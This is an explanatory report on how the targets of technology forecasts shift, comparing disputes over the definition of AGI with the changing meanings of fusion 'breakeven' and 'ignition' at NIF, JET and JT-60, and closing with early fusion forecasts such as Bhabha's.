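# Goalpost shifting in technology forecasts: fusion power and artificial intelligence

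## What a forecast fixes, and how its target can move

A technology forecast is a claim that some technical event will happen by some date, for example that a power station will run on nuclear fusion by 2050 or that a computer will match people at most kinds of mental work by 2030. Fusion power would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, the process that heats the sun, and researchers have pursued it since the 1950s. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for a machine with abilities about as broad as a person's. People have confidently predicted dates for both for decades. They have also argued at length over whether forecasts came true, because the meaning of terms like "breakeven" or "human-level" can change between the time someone makes a forecast and the time someone judges it.

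People call this "moving the goalposts", usually as an accusation. The phrase is about a century old. In May 1924 the House of Commons debated a bill for proportional representation, which would have helped the Liberals, who had just come third in a general election. According to Hansard (1924), the record of the British Parliament, the Labour member George Hardie answered that the Liberals "want to shift the goal posts because they cannot play any more". Word Histories' *the phrase ‘to move the goalposts’* (2019) lists no earlier figurative use. Peter Reitan's *An American Football Idiom . . . from Canada?!?* (2019) disputes the common view that the phrase is British, but its oldest example dates from 1932, eight years after Hardie. Its evidence on later use is stronger. The phrase was in regular use in British Columbia from the 1950s, and it spread in the United States after 1974, when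 the National Football League moved its goalposts.

In Reitan's example from 1932, some Democrats wanted to change the party's nominating rule in the middle of its convention. Jimmy Walker, the mayor of New York, supported the change but wanted it to wait until the next convention. Dropping the rule now, he said, was like moving the posts during a game. American football had literally moved its posts in 1927, when the colleges and the professionals set them back from the goal line to the end of the field. By Reitan's figures, successful field goals fell from 296 to 60 in a year. Anyone who saw only those totals would have concluded that kickers had become less skilled.

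### The parts of a forecast

In an invented example, an engineer tells her local newspaper in 2026, "Drones will be delivering in Ashby by 2030." Two neighbours, Ruth and Tom, save the article. In the spring of 2030, the hospital starts flying blood samples to two clinics by drone, with a pilot on the ground steering each one. Residents cannot order drone deliveries until March 2031. The town council pays for landing pads in 2029, two years later than it had promised. Was the engineer right?

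Whether the engineer was right depends first on the milestone, the event that the forecast is about. She was right if the milestone is drones carrying goods, as Ruth assumes, but wrong if it is a service that townspeople can use, as Tom assumes. Both read the forecast in good faith. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from a maker of forecasting software, gives a real question with the same defect: "Will Waymo expand to London?" For a driverless-taxi company, "expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and those arrive months apart.

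Suppose that Ruth gives way and they settle on a public service. They still need resolution criteria, the written conditions for deciding whether the milestone has been reached. They must settle how many addresses the service has to reach, whether a person may steer, and whether a free trial counts. Metaculus is a website where people put probabilities on future events. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* ask question writers to define each term, name an authoritative source, and provide a fallback in case that source stops publishing. They also recommend checking whether a clairvoyant who saw the whole future could say definitively whether the event had happened. Metaculus' separate *Question Approval Checklist* has moderators check that the headline claims neither more nor less than the criteria. This matters because most people remember the headline.

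Precise criteria can still fail to capture the event a forecast is about. Gil, in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, describes a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one in time, but the contract required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give any, so the market paid out on "no".

The deadline in the cutting is also ambiguous. Ruth reads "by 2030" as the last day of that year and Tom reads it as the first, so even if the hospital flights count, they disagree about whether the flights came in time. They also disagree about how confident the engineer was when she said "will". Tom heard a promise, and if no drone ever flies he will mark her down as wrong. Ruth heard an enthusiast's 60 percent. A careful forecaster who says 60 percent expects the event not to happen four times in ten, so one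 missed event cannot show whether Tom or Ruth has judged the engineer fairly.

Conditions are what the forecaster assumes, most often funding. If the engineer had said "provided the council pays for the pads in 2027", the late payment would have voided the forecast, and she would have been neither right nor wrong. She did not state that condition. Ruth thinks everybody understood it, but Tom thinks invoking it now is an excuse.

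Finally, a forecast needs a resolver, the person, panel or source that applies the criteria. If none is chosen in advance, the people involved often have to find one in a hurry. Gil recounts a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly from a cultured animal product (grown from cells, without slaughter) for less than $100. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant"; one candidate was a test kitchen that gave its cultured meat away. The bettors had to bring in an arbiter, who was still unsure afterwards whether the ruling was correct. Metaculus avoids a late search for a resolver by having its own administrators make every ruling, and it forbids users to judge questions they wrote.

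### Five changes, and who gains from them

Definitional drift is any change, announced or not, in what counts as reaching a milestone after someone has forecast it. It becomes goalpost shifting when the change is unannounced and alters the verdict on the forecast. Barry Popik's *Moving the goal posts* points out that posts can move in, which makes scoring easier, or out, which makes it harder, and that the charge covers both. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article, Musser thinks that AI has seen both, first as the field raised the threshold after each success so that machines still fell short, and now as the leading companies try to eliminate it.

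This report distinguishes five changes to a forecast: someone can make the criteria stricter, make them looser, use the same name for a different quantity, postpone the date, or add a condition later. Only postponing the date leaves the definition unchanged. A reader can detect the other four by applying the original criteria to the current facts and comparing the result with the claimed outcome.

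If the old criteria give a yes and the speaker gives a no, someone has raised the bar. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* offers the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. It had been the best-known test of machine intelligence since 1950, yet when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed it in 2025 the result barely made the news. The obvious gainer is a critic who once said that machines would never manage such a thing and would like to keep a reputation for judgement. (Researchers know the pattern as the "AI effect".)

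Lowering the bar has the reverse effect, because success is announced when the old criteria haven't been met. The people suspected of this have something to sell. NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost*, an opinion column, notes that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that AI runs on, declared AGI achieved in March 2026 and again in September, the second time along with news of 400,000 more Nvidia processors. It also quotes Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, as accepting that the definition is being "watered down" and that fundraising is one reason for the hype. OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round in March 2026. The column doesn't give an earlier, stricter definition from Huang, so it shows that his standard is generous, and perhaps self-serving, but not that he lowered it.

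OpenAI is easier to check because its 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When the company released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" and said he personally thought "we're there". *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, notes that the launch materials did not compare Astra with the charter's definition and left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks. It concedes that the omission proves nothing about Astra either way. Still, a personal judgement had replaced the written test, and it is a much easier standard to meet.

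Sometimes a forecast's target keeps its name while the quantity being measured changes. Tech Trenches relays a report that OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft, its largest partner, tied AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit, whereas the charter's test is about ability. A mediocre system that sold well could pass the contract's test, while a brilliant one given away for free would fail. In fusion, a 2013 claim about laser experiments compared the energy released with the energy the fuel absorbed, which left out most of the energy in the laser beam. Changing the measure is harmless when everybody can see the change. According to TechRadar's *Forget Skynet, the AI we already have is dangerous enough*, Huang has also suggested asking whether AI is "generating profitable tokens" (tokens are the fragments of text that a language model produces). That measure suits a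 firm that sells the machinery to its customers, but he offered it as a replacement for AGI and did not call it AGI.

In a date slip, the criteria stay the same and the expected year moves later. In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) looks back on 60 years in plasma physics and recalls that the reactor was 10 years away when the research programmes were 10 years old, and 20 years away when they were 20 years old. If a reactor is always *t* years away when the programme is *t* years old, the promised date is 2*t* years after the start, so it moves two years later for each year of work. Under the old joke that fusion is always 30 years away, the date moves only one year later per year. Such a date can suit a laboratory seeking funds, because it is near enough to justify the next grant but too far off for the current funder to hold the laboratory to it. Turchi blames optimism that ran ahead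 of the facts. His example may not be a pure date slip, because the old briefings promised "the reactor", while his current guess of more than 50 years is for "a commercially viable reactor", which could be a stricter criterion.

Readers can identify a condition that someone added afterwards by checking whether it appears in the original forecast. The most common is adequate funding ("we would have done it with proper funding"), which excuses a forecaster who missed. Critics add conditions too. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, argues that AGI cannot have arrived because people still dispute whether it has, and the dispute would have ended if a machine had truly crossed the threshold. But none of the four definitions of AGI it lists requires unanimous agreement. People who hold four different definitions would keep disagreeing about a very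 capable machine, perhaps forever.

Two parties can have opposing interests in how a term is defined. Before April 2026, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft were due to end once it reached AGI, so OpenAI stood to gain from a loose definition of AGI and Microsoft from a strict one. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, as Scientific American reported. Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) published six months later, the payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", which the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) read as the end of the AGI clause. OpenAI then had less to gain from a loose definition, but Microsoft also had less reason to contest one. Brockman's "AGI era" followed 129 days after the new deal.

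### Drift without a culprit

People can gain from a definition without having chosen it for that reason. Hanna and Bender (2025) come close to inferring motive from gain in *The Myth of AGI*, where they write that definitions of AGI vary mainly to suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it, or the mystique of a fringe ideology. The $100 billion threshold fits that description well. The charter's definition fits it less well, at least for Microsoft, which invested a year later. A motive is a reason to check the old criteria, but it can't replace that check.

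A forecast's target often drifts without anyone having a motive to move it. The first definition may have been too vague to apply, as with the cultured-meat bet, so anyone who judges it has to add something. Or people may learn how much a milestone shows. Before 1997, many people treated chess as a proxy for thinking. That year IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, but it could do very little else. Someone who thought less of chess afterwards may have been protecting human pride or may have learned something about chess, and an observer can't tell which from the change of view alone.

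The target can also move without anyone changing their mind. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, holds that AGI arrived with the first large language models because they were general, even though they were barely articulate; he and Peter Norvig said so in print in 2023. Joscha Bach, whom Musser also interviewed, thinks AGI would have to learn better than people do from far less reading. If newspapers quote Agüera y Arcas one year and Bach the next, the public meaning of "AGI" will be very different even though neither man has changed his view. Showing that someone has shifted the goalposts therefore requires comparing statements by the same person or institution at two dates.

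### Revising the estimate and revising the target

Good forecasters often change their numbers. If the engineer lowers her forecast from 70 percent to 40 percent after a drone crashes in a neighbouring town, she has revised her estimate of the same event. If she instead decides that hospital flights will count, she has changed the target. The two changes are easy to confuse because they can produce similar headlines.

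Let P(*M* by *T*) be the probability that milestone *M* happens by deadline *T*, and let *N* be an easier milestone, meaning that anything that achieves *M* also achieves *N*. On the same evidence, P(*N* by *T*) is always at least as high as P(*M* by *T*), and usually higher. The engineer could consistently give a 40 percent chance to a public service and a 75 percent chance to drones carrying goods of any kind. If she quotes the 40 in January and the 75 in June, and calls the milestone "drone delivery" both times, her readers will think the prospects improved in between, even if her estimates never changed. Moving the deadline from 2030 to 2035 can also raise the probability without new evidence, because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2035.

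Metaculus lets forecasters update their predictions as often as they like until a question closes, but it calls changes to the question itself "highly discouraged" once it has opened, because they could alter details people have already relied on. Moderators normally record any change beside the question. Parallel Forecast's *Guidelines* also put version numbers on resolution conditions, as programmers do with software, so that a probability stays attached to the wording it was meant for.

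### Why fusion and AI

Fusion energy is measured in joules, so two physicists who disagree about whether an experiment "broke even" can each state which energy they divided by which. Any remaining dispute is usually about the word. AI has no agreed unit. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, remarks that AGI has "no canonical operationalization", meaning no standard way to turn the word into a test. Huxiu reports that OpenAI defines AGI by economic value, DeepMind by a profile of cognitive abilities, Anthropic by the acceleration of research, and François Chollet, who designs tests for AI, by how efficiently a system learns.

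Even when AI progress is measured in numbers, the results depend on the test setup and the success rate required. Huxiu reports that Astra's score on the same set of problems can vary by 37 percentage points with the interface between the model and the test. It also reports that the length of work Astra can do alone drops from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50 to 80 percent.

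This contrast makes the two fields useful to compare. Targets have moved in fusion as well as in AI, even though anyone could have specified the fusion quantity to the joule. Vagueness therefore can't fully explain the shifts, and sharper definitions alone wouldn't prevent them. A unit makes a substitution easy to detect once somebody asks for the denominator, but a press release can still leave the denominator out.

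## Checking a fusion claim: what "breakeven" and "ignition" have meant

Fusion gain is the fusion energy released divided by the energy put in. Most disputes about gain concern which input energy to count, because energy passes through several stages on its way to the fuel and some is lost at each stage. The same experiment can have a gain above 1 with one denominator and far below 1 with another.

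A hypothetical fusion plant draws 100 megajoules (MJ) of electricity for one run. Its heaters deliver 70 MJ to the reaction vessel and waste the rest. The fuel is a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have separated into nuclei and electrons, and it absorbs 63 MJ of the delivered heat. Some of the nuclei then fuse, releasing 140 MJ. A steam turbine collects all 210 MJ of heat, 140 MJ from fusion and 70 MJ from the heaters, and turns 40 percent of it into 84 MJ of electricity.

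| Measure | Formula | Invented plant |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel gain | fusion energy ÷ energy the fuel absorbs | 140 ÷ 63 = 2.2 |
| Scientific gain | fusion energy ÷ heating or laser energy delivered | 140 ÷ 70 = 2.0 |
| Wall-plug gain | fusion energy ÷ electricity drawn | 140 ÷ 100 = 1.4 |
| Engineering gain | (electricity generated − electricity drawn) ÷ electricity drawn | (84 − 100) ÷ 100 = −0.16 |

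Three of the four numbers look good, but the plant has to buy 16 MJ before it can run again. The formulas come from *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021), which compiles the results of fusion experiments since the 1950s. Breakeven means a value of 1 for the first three measures and 0 for engineering gain.

Two other kinds of breakeven don't fit in the table. One is extrapolated breakeven, which applies to experiments that leave out half the intended fuel. Most reactor designs burn deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, because that mixture reacts far more readily than any alternative. Tritium is radioactive and hardly exists in nature, so many machines run on deuterium alone, and their operators calculate how much fusion power the same plasma would have released with tritium in it. The machine reaches extrapolated breakeven when that calculated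 power equals the heating power actually delivered, even if the machine never produced that much fusion power.

A fusion plant reaches commercial breakeven when its lifetime electricity sales cover the cost of building and running it. In the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated 2026), John Holdren, a former White House science adviser who trained as a plasma physicist, reports that the fuel pellets for the best laser experiment cost around $10,000 each when he last checked. With an optimistic rate of conversion to electricity, the best shot so far would have produced about 5 MJ, or 1.4 kilowatt-hours, worth about 14 cents at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. At those prices, a laser plant could pass every energy test in the table and still lose almost $10,000 a shot.

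### How much gain a power station needs

The scientific gain at which a plant stops buying electricity follows from two efficiencies. Let *h* be the share of the heaters' electricity that arrives as heating, and let *g* be the share of heat that the turbine turns into electricity. To deliver one unit of heating, the plant draws 1/*h* units of electricity. Fusion adds *Q* units of heat, where *Q* is the scientific gain, so the turbine receives *Q* + 1 units and generates *g*(*Q* + 1). Setting generation equal to consumption gives

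*Q* = 1/(*h* × *g*) − 1.

A magnetic machine with 70 percent efficient heating and a 40 percent efficient turbine breaks even at a gain of about 2.6. A laser that turns 1 percent of its electricity into light needs a gain of about 249 with the same turbine. Most of that difference comes from the laser's inefficiency rather than the fuel. Wurzel and Hsu assume 10 percent efficiency for the lasers of a future plant, which lowers the required gain to 24.

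The formula assumes that the turbine captures all the heat and that only the heaters draw power. If the turbine doesn't capture the heaters' own energy, the magnetic machine needs a scientific gain of 3.6 instead of 2.6. If it captures all the heat but the pumps, magnets and refrigerators draw half as much electricity as the heaters, the machine needs about 4.4. A reactor also has to make its own tritium from lithium in its walls, and that reaction gives off heat. Wurzel and Hsu estimate the extra heat at about 15 percent of output, which would lower the required gain from 2.6 to about 2.1. They also consider a machine that recovers 95 percent of its output as electricity and heats its fuel at 90 percent efficiency, which would break even on electricity at a scientific gain of only 0.17. A plant could therefore sell electricity without reaching scientific breakeven, although most plants that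 reached it would still have to buy electricity.

John Lawson, the British engineer who first worked out these requirements in 1955, asked much the same question. He wanted the conditions for a "useful" reactor and assumed that it could turn a third of its output back into useful energy. Putting 1/3 in place of *h* × *g* gives 3 − 1, or a gain of 2, which was Lawson's threshold. (His ratio was fuel gain, since he ignored losses on the way to the fuel.) Today "the Lawson criterion" usually means ignition, which is a different condition. Wurzel and Hsu used the phrase that way themselves, but in their 2025 update to the compilation, *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, they note that Lawson's own threshold was a gain of 2 and ask writers to specify which criteria they mean.

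A fusion plant must produce more electricity than it uses to have any to sell. Wurzel and Hsu's rule of thumb is that scientific gain times heating efficiency should be at least 10, which means a scientific gain of about 20 for magnetic machines and 100 for lasers.

### Two meanings of ignition

When deuterium and tritium fuse, they produce a neutron, which carries off four-fifths of the energy, and a helium nucleus, or alpha particle, which carries the rest. The neutron flies out of the plasma. The alpha particle can stay and heat the fuel around it. In the older sense, ignition is the point at which this self-heating covers all the losses:

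alpha heating ≥ losses by radiation + losses by conduction.

A magnetic machine that reached ignition could switch its heaters off. Its scientific gain, the ratio of fusion power to heating power, would then have no upper limit because the heating power would be zero. Laser machines work in single pulses and need the laser to start each one, so their gain stays finite. For these machines, ignition means that a hot spot at the centre of the fuel heats itself faster than it cools and the burn begins to spread into the colder fuel around it.

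The second meaning of ignition compares energies. Laser physicists could not agree on a definition, so in 1997 a US National Academies review defined ignition as fusion energy greater than laser energy. This is the same as a scientific gain above 1, or scientific breakeven.

A laser experiment can meet the first definition but not the second, because a burn may start to spread and then die before it releases as much energy as the laser delivered. The order of the milestones also depends on the type of machine. A magnetic machine would pass scientific breakeven well before it ignited. In a laser machine, only about 6 percent of the light's energy ends up in the fuel if the beams strike the fuel pellet directly, and less than 1 percent if they make x-rays first, so the fuel has to ignite before the experiment can come near breakeven.

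### The shot of September 2013

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, fires 192 laser beams into a metal can the size of a pencil eraser. The inside of the can gives off x-rays, which blast the surface off a capsule smaller than a peppercorn and push its fuel inwards. On 28 September 2013, a 1.8 MJ laser pulse released about 14 kilojoules (kJ), or 0.014 MJ, of fusion energy, a scientific gain of about 0.008. Clery (2013), in *Fusion "Breakthrough" at NIF?*, compared the energy of the laser pulse to that of a two-tonne truck travelling at 160 km/h, and the fusion energy to that of a baseball at half that speed.

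The next day Edward Moses, who ran the laser programme, wrote in a memo to collaborating laboratories that the energy from the target had exceeded "the input energy of the imploding D–T fuel", and he called this "scientific break-even" (quoted in Kramer, 2013, *A muted milestone for the National Ignition Facility*).

Livermore had previously used "scientific breakeven" to mean something else. *Scientific Breakeven for Fusion Energy*, a one-page note from October 2013, collects the earlier definitions. H. G. Ahlstrom's 1981 survey of Livermore's laser work defined scientific breakeven as a target gain of 1, where target gain is the laser physicists' name for scientific gain. In 2007 Moses himself described NIF's goal as releasing more energy than its laser pulse contained "and achieving scientific breakeven". At a stretch, his "and" could be read as joining two separate goals, but Ahlstrom's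 definition is unambiguous. The note calculates that NIF's best shot at that point fell short of the traditional standard by a factor of 125.

The claim fails under the laboratory's old criterion, which was partly Moses's own, but holds under the one in his memo. Moses named his denominator, but in the passages that Kramer and Clery report, he did not mention that the laboratory had used a different one for decades. This is goalpost shifting because he gave an old name to a quantity that was easier to achieve, though he did so in an internal memo and not in a public announcement. A US government shutdown had barred the laboratory from making any announcements.

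The public accounts that followed were mostly better than the memo. BBC News' *Nuclear fusion milestone passed at US lab*, which broke the story internationally on 7 October, wrote that the fusion energy exceeded the energy "being absorbed by the fuel". It did not call this breakeven, and it described the result as a step short of ignition, which it defined by the energy of the lasers. The laboratory's scientists published the result in *Nature* the following February. Their paper, *Fuel gain exceeding unity in an inertially confined fusion implosion* (Hurricane, Callahan and colleagues, 2014), called it fuel gain and stated in its first sentence that nobody had yet achieved ignition. A news item on the paper, *Fusion energy* (2014), also distinguished fuel gain from ignition, but it defined ignition by the energy "used to confine the fuel", which could mean the laser light, the x-rays or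 the motion of the capsule.

Other outlets left out what the energy output was being compared with. Physics Today's *Confusion plagues fusion news from the National Ignition Facility in California* (2013) reviewed the coverage and found that Engineering.com had run the headline "Fusion reaction produces net energy" and that Petroleum News had made the same mistake. NBC, the *Telegraph* and Ars Technica got it right. The BBC's report was correct, so the errors came in when other writers shortened it. Cutting a few words turns "more energy than the fuel absorbed" into "more energy than went in", which was wrong by a factor of more than a hundred.

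Specialists disagreed about how much energy had reached the fuel. Kramer gives about 4 kJ. *The significance of the latest NIF results* (Betti and McCrory, 2013) gives 10 kJ, of which 5 kJ went into the central hot spot. Hurricane and colleagues estimate 10.2 to 12.0 kJ for all the fuel and 3.5 to 4.2 kJ for the hot spot, so Kramer's figure is probably the hot spot alone. Dividing 14 kJ by Kramer's 4 kJ gives a gain of 3.5, while dividing it by the energy in all the fuel gives 1.2 to 1.4. The choice of denominator also affects which shot first exceeded a gain of 1. In Kramer's *Lab reports big advance in laser fusion quest* (2013), Moses compared the 8 kJ from a shot that August with "the 5 kJ of energy that produced the plasma", which would already make a gain of 1.6. Laser Focus World's *Assessing progress on laser fusion* (2014) notes that the August shot fell just short of 1 by the *Nature*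 paper's count. Clery describes the memo's denominator as the x-ray energy absorbed to implode the capsule. That can't be right if he means everything the capsule absorbed, because the fuel receives only a fraction of it.

These disagreements are a good reason to distrust fuel gain as a milestone. Nobody measures the energy in the fuel directly. Hurricane and colleagues infer it from the neutrons, the x-ray images and a model of the implosion, and their alternative models put the September gain between 1.04 and 1.44. By contrast, the operators set and record the laser energy. Researchers also still use different denominators for fuel gain. Wurzel and Hsu's update lists a 2021 result from OMEGA, a laser at the University of Rochester, as the first fuel gain for a method that shines the laser straight onto the capsule. The denominator there is the energy of the hot spot, and the scientific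 gain was 0.02.

The physics of the September shot was still important. Betti and McCrory, who worked at Rochester, compare laser fusion to a petrol engine, in which a spark has to ignite the rest of the fuel. In this shot, alpha particles strengthened the spark before it died, and that self-heating probably caused about half of the fusion reactions. Betti and McCrory consider this more significant than the fuel releasing more energy than it absorbed. They explain why laser physicists were excited without using the word "breakeven", and they state that the output was less than 1 percent of the laser energy.

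### From the threshold to a gain of four

On 8 August 2021, a NIF shot released more than 1.3 MJ, for a scientific gain of about 0.7. The laboratory announced that it was "at the threshold of fusion ignition", according to World Nuclear News' *Laser fusion approaches the milestone of ignition*. Later analysis showed that the hot spot had ignited and the burn had started to spread, so the shot met the Lawson criterion for ignition but not the National Academies' definition. The laboratory specified which test the shot had passed in the title of its technical report, which included the phrase "Lawson criterion for ignition exceeded".

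NIF's December 2022 shot met the original criterion without qualification, though late. It released 3.15 MJ from 2.05 MJ of laser light, a gain of 1.5. The energy figures are repeated in heise online's *National Ignition Facility reports new energy record in nuclear fusion*. The result met both the National Academies' definition from 25 years earlier and the definition of breakeven that the 2013 memo had abandoned. AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026) describes a target gain above 1 as the project's goal since 2009.

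By May 2025 eight shots had passed a gain of 1. The best, in April 2025, released 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ of laser energy, a gain of 4.13. The same target design had earlier reached a gain of 2.4, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) attributes the difference to a better-made target and better laser delivery. Gain can therefore differ by a factor of 1.7 between two shots of the same design, so a record shows the machine's best performance rather than its typical performance. In February 2026 NIF's director reported increased damage to the optics and a temporary limit on the laser's energy (Brunton, 2026, *National Ignition Facility Update*).

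None of these gains counts the electricity that charged the laser. Victor Gilinsky, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, estimates that the December 2022 shot released about one percent of the total energy put in, which implies an input of roughly 300 MJ. Holdren's figures for April 2025 imply an input of 400 MJ. The wall-plug row in the table below uses both figures.

| Test | September 2013 | August 2021 | December 2022 | April 2025 |
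|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion energy released | 0.014 MJ | 1.3 MJ | 3.15 MJ | 8.6 MJ |
| Laser energy delivered | 1.8 MJ | about 1.9 MJ | 2.05 MJ | 2.08 MJ |
| Fuel gain above 1 (the 2013 memo's "scientific break-even") | yes, 1.2–1.4 | yes | yes | yes |
| Ignition by the Lawson criterion | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Scientific gain | 0.008 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 4.13 |
| Scientific breakeven, and ignition as the National Academies define it | no | no | yes | yes |
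| Wall-plug gain, at 300–400 MJ of electricity | under 0.0001 | 0.003–0.004 | 0.008–0.011 | 0.02–0.03 |
| Engineering breakeven | no | no | no | no |
| Commercial breakeven | no | no | no | no |

The table has no row for extrapolated breakeven because all four shots used tritium. NIF's laser turns only 0.5 to 0.7 percent of its electricity into light, so with a 40 percent efficient turbine the facility would need a scientific gain of 350 to 500 to supply itself, about a hundred times the gain of its best shot.

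### JET, JT-60 and two adjustments

Magnetic machines hold the plasma in place for seconds at a time, so their operators usually calculate gain by dividing fusion power by heating power, instead of energy by energy. The best-known result comes from the Joint European Torus (JET) in England, a tokamak, or doughnut-shaped magnetic bottle. In 1997 JET reached about 16 megawatts (MW) of fusion power while its heaters injected about 24 MW, a ratio of 0.67. Wurzel and Hsu put the gain at 0.64. By either figure, it remains the highest scientific gain of any tokamak.

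JET's physicists also had a second way of calculating gain. While a plasma is warming up, some of the heating power goes into raising its temperature and not into replacing what it loses. JET's formula subtracts that part from the denominator:

gain = fusion power ÷ (heating power absorbed − rate at which the plasma's stored energy is rising).

The ratio of 0.67 is simply 16 ÷ 24, with nothing subtracted. If 6 of the 24 MW were still going into warming the plasma, subtracting them would lower the denominator to 18 and raise the gain to 0.89 with no extra fusion. The argument for the subtraction is that a power station would run steadily, and in a steady plasma no power goes into raising the temperature. But if a plasma never became steady, we don't know that it would have kept up the same fusion power. Wurzel and Hsu object instead that the subtraction moves breakeven from a gain of exactly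 1 to a value that depends on how fast the plasma was warming. To compare machines, they convert JET's data to the method of TFTR, an American tokamak whose physicists didn't make the subtraction.

The Japanese tokamak JT-60 has the highest number of all, a gain of 1.25 in 1998. JT-60 ran without tritium, so this was an extrapolated gain, and it depends on the assumption that the plasma would have stayed as hot, dense and well insulated with half its deuterium replaced. That may well be roughly true. JT-60 also used JET's subtraction, according to Wurzel and Hsu, so the figure probably contains both adjustments. For their chart of scientific gain over time they count only fusion energy that an experiment actually released. On that basis JT-60's 1.25 is a statement about the quality of its plasma, and no tokamak has yet broken even. (ITER and SPARC, two tokamaks under construction, have targets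 of 10 and 2.)

Some claims give the triple product instead of gain. The triple product is the plasma's density times its temperature times the time it holds its heat. Physicists like it because it summarizes progress in one number, but it doesn't translate into a gain unless the temperature is also right. MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, reached a triple product that would mean breakeven in a good tokamak, but its fuel was at 2.6 kiloelectronvolts (about 30 million degrees), and the comparison assumes about 20 kiloelectronvolts. TFTR holds the triple-product record for tokamaks, but its best scientific gain was 0.27, less than half of JET's.

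The word "record" needs the same care. In 2023 JET released 69 MJ in one run, more than any fusion experiment before it and eight times as much as NIF's best shot. Its gain was 0.37 by Wurzel and Hsu's count, or 33 percent by Holdren's, because the aim was to sustain the plasma rather than maximise the gain. A headline about the record was accurate, but the run was further from breakeven than JET had been in 1997.

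### Plasma progress or net power

The case for scientific gain is that it isolates the part of the problem that physicists don't yet know how to solve. It counts every loss between the vessel wall and the fuel, such as laser light that bounces off the target, so it is harder to inflate than fuel gain. It leaves out the efficiency of the heaters and lasers, which engineers can improve separately. That can be reasonable for a facility like NIF, which mainly supports the US nuclear weapons stockpile and whose laser wasn't designed to save electricity. If a 10 percent efficient laser had delivered the April 2025 pulse, the wall-plug gain would have been about 0.4 instead of 0.02 or 0.03, but the fuel would have behaved the same way. Wurzel and Hsu conclude that scientific gain is the better guide to the remaining "physics risk".

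They don't claim that it measures how close fusion is to supplying the grid. They compare reaching a wall-plug gain of 1, which no machine has approached, to the Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk.

Critics reply that the public isn't asking about physics risk. When Jennifer Granholm, then the US energy secretary, announced the December 2022 result, she linked it to abundant carbon-free energy and to a presidential goal of commercial fusion within a decade. Gilinsky objects that she "forgot" the electricity used to power the lasers. Holdren uses "true energy breakeven" only for a machine that could generate as much electricity as it draws. In 2023 JET drew about 500 MW and produced fusion power that might have made 7 MW of electricity, which is short of Holdren's measure by a factor of 70. NIF's best shot is short by a factor of 80. NIF's scientific gain is more than ten times that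 of JET's 2023 run, but the two perform about the same when all the electricity is counted.

The critics are right about how the public understands these claims, and the headlines of 2013 are good evidence of that. They are less fair about who made misleading statements. By Gilinsky's account, Granholm correctly compared the fusion energy with the energy the light beams supplied. An Energy Department video he also quotes is harder to defend, because it describes Livermore as producing more energy "than was used to start the process", and starting the process took hundreds of megajoules of electricity. The American Physical Society's *Lighting a Star on Earth* (2025), a press release about NIF's later shots, has the same fault, because it explains target gain in terms of the energy "used to initiate the reaction".

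Critics can also use a familiar term for a stricter test. Holdren writes that 70 years of research have not reached "so-called 'scientific feasibility'", by which he means getting more energy from fusion than was put into the system. The 2013 note used the term for a gain of 1 relative to the laser energy, which NIF passed in 2022. Holdren has changed his standard only if he once accepted the weaker one. Gilinsky argues that fusion still awaits its equivalent of Enrico Fermi's 1942 reactor, which produced the first controlled chain reaction in uranium. But Fermi's reactor generated no electricity either. It showed that a reaction could sustain itself, and the closest equivalent in fusion is ignition, not net power.

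Most of this argument would disappear if announcements compared the fusion energy released with both the laser energy and the electricity used to produce it. For April 2025, NIF would report that it released 8.6 MJ of fusion energy from 2.08 MJ of laser light, which took 300 to 400 MJ of electricity to produce.

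## Reading slipped dates: seventy years of fusion forecasts

When a fusion date passes without a reactor, the forecaster may have been too optimistic, readers may be judging a different event from the one the forecaster named, or the forecast may have depended on money that nobody provided. Readers need the original wording to tell these apart, but most of the famous fusion forecasts circulate in paraphrase.

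### Bhabha's two decades

The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha made the best-known early forecast in August 1955, when he opened the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, in Geneva. He predicted that within two decades "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner", and that this would solve the world's energy problem forever (quoted in IAEA 2008, a commemorative booklet from the International Atomic Energy Agency).

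TIME's *The Atomic Future*, a report from the conference, gave a more demanding milestone, that people would be converting fusion energy into "useful electric power" by 1975. Bhabha may have said so outside his speech, since the magazine also reports that he insisted to doubters that he was being conservative. A later IAEA article applied a looser standard, calling his forecast true "in some sense" because within twenty years tokamaks had held a plasma at one kiloelectronvolt (about 12 million degrees) and it had given off neutrons.

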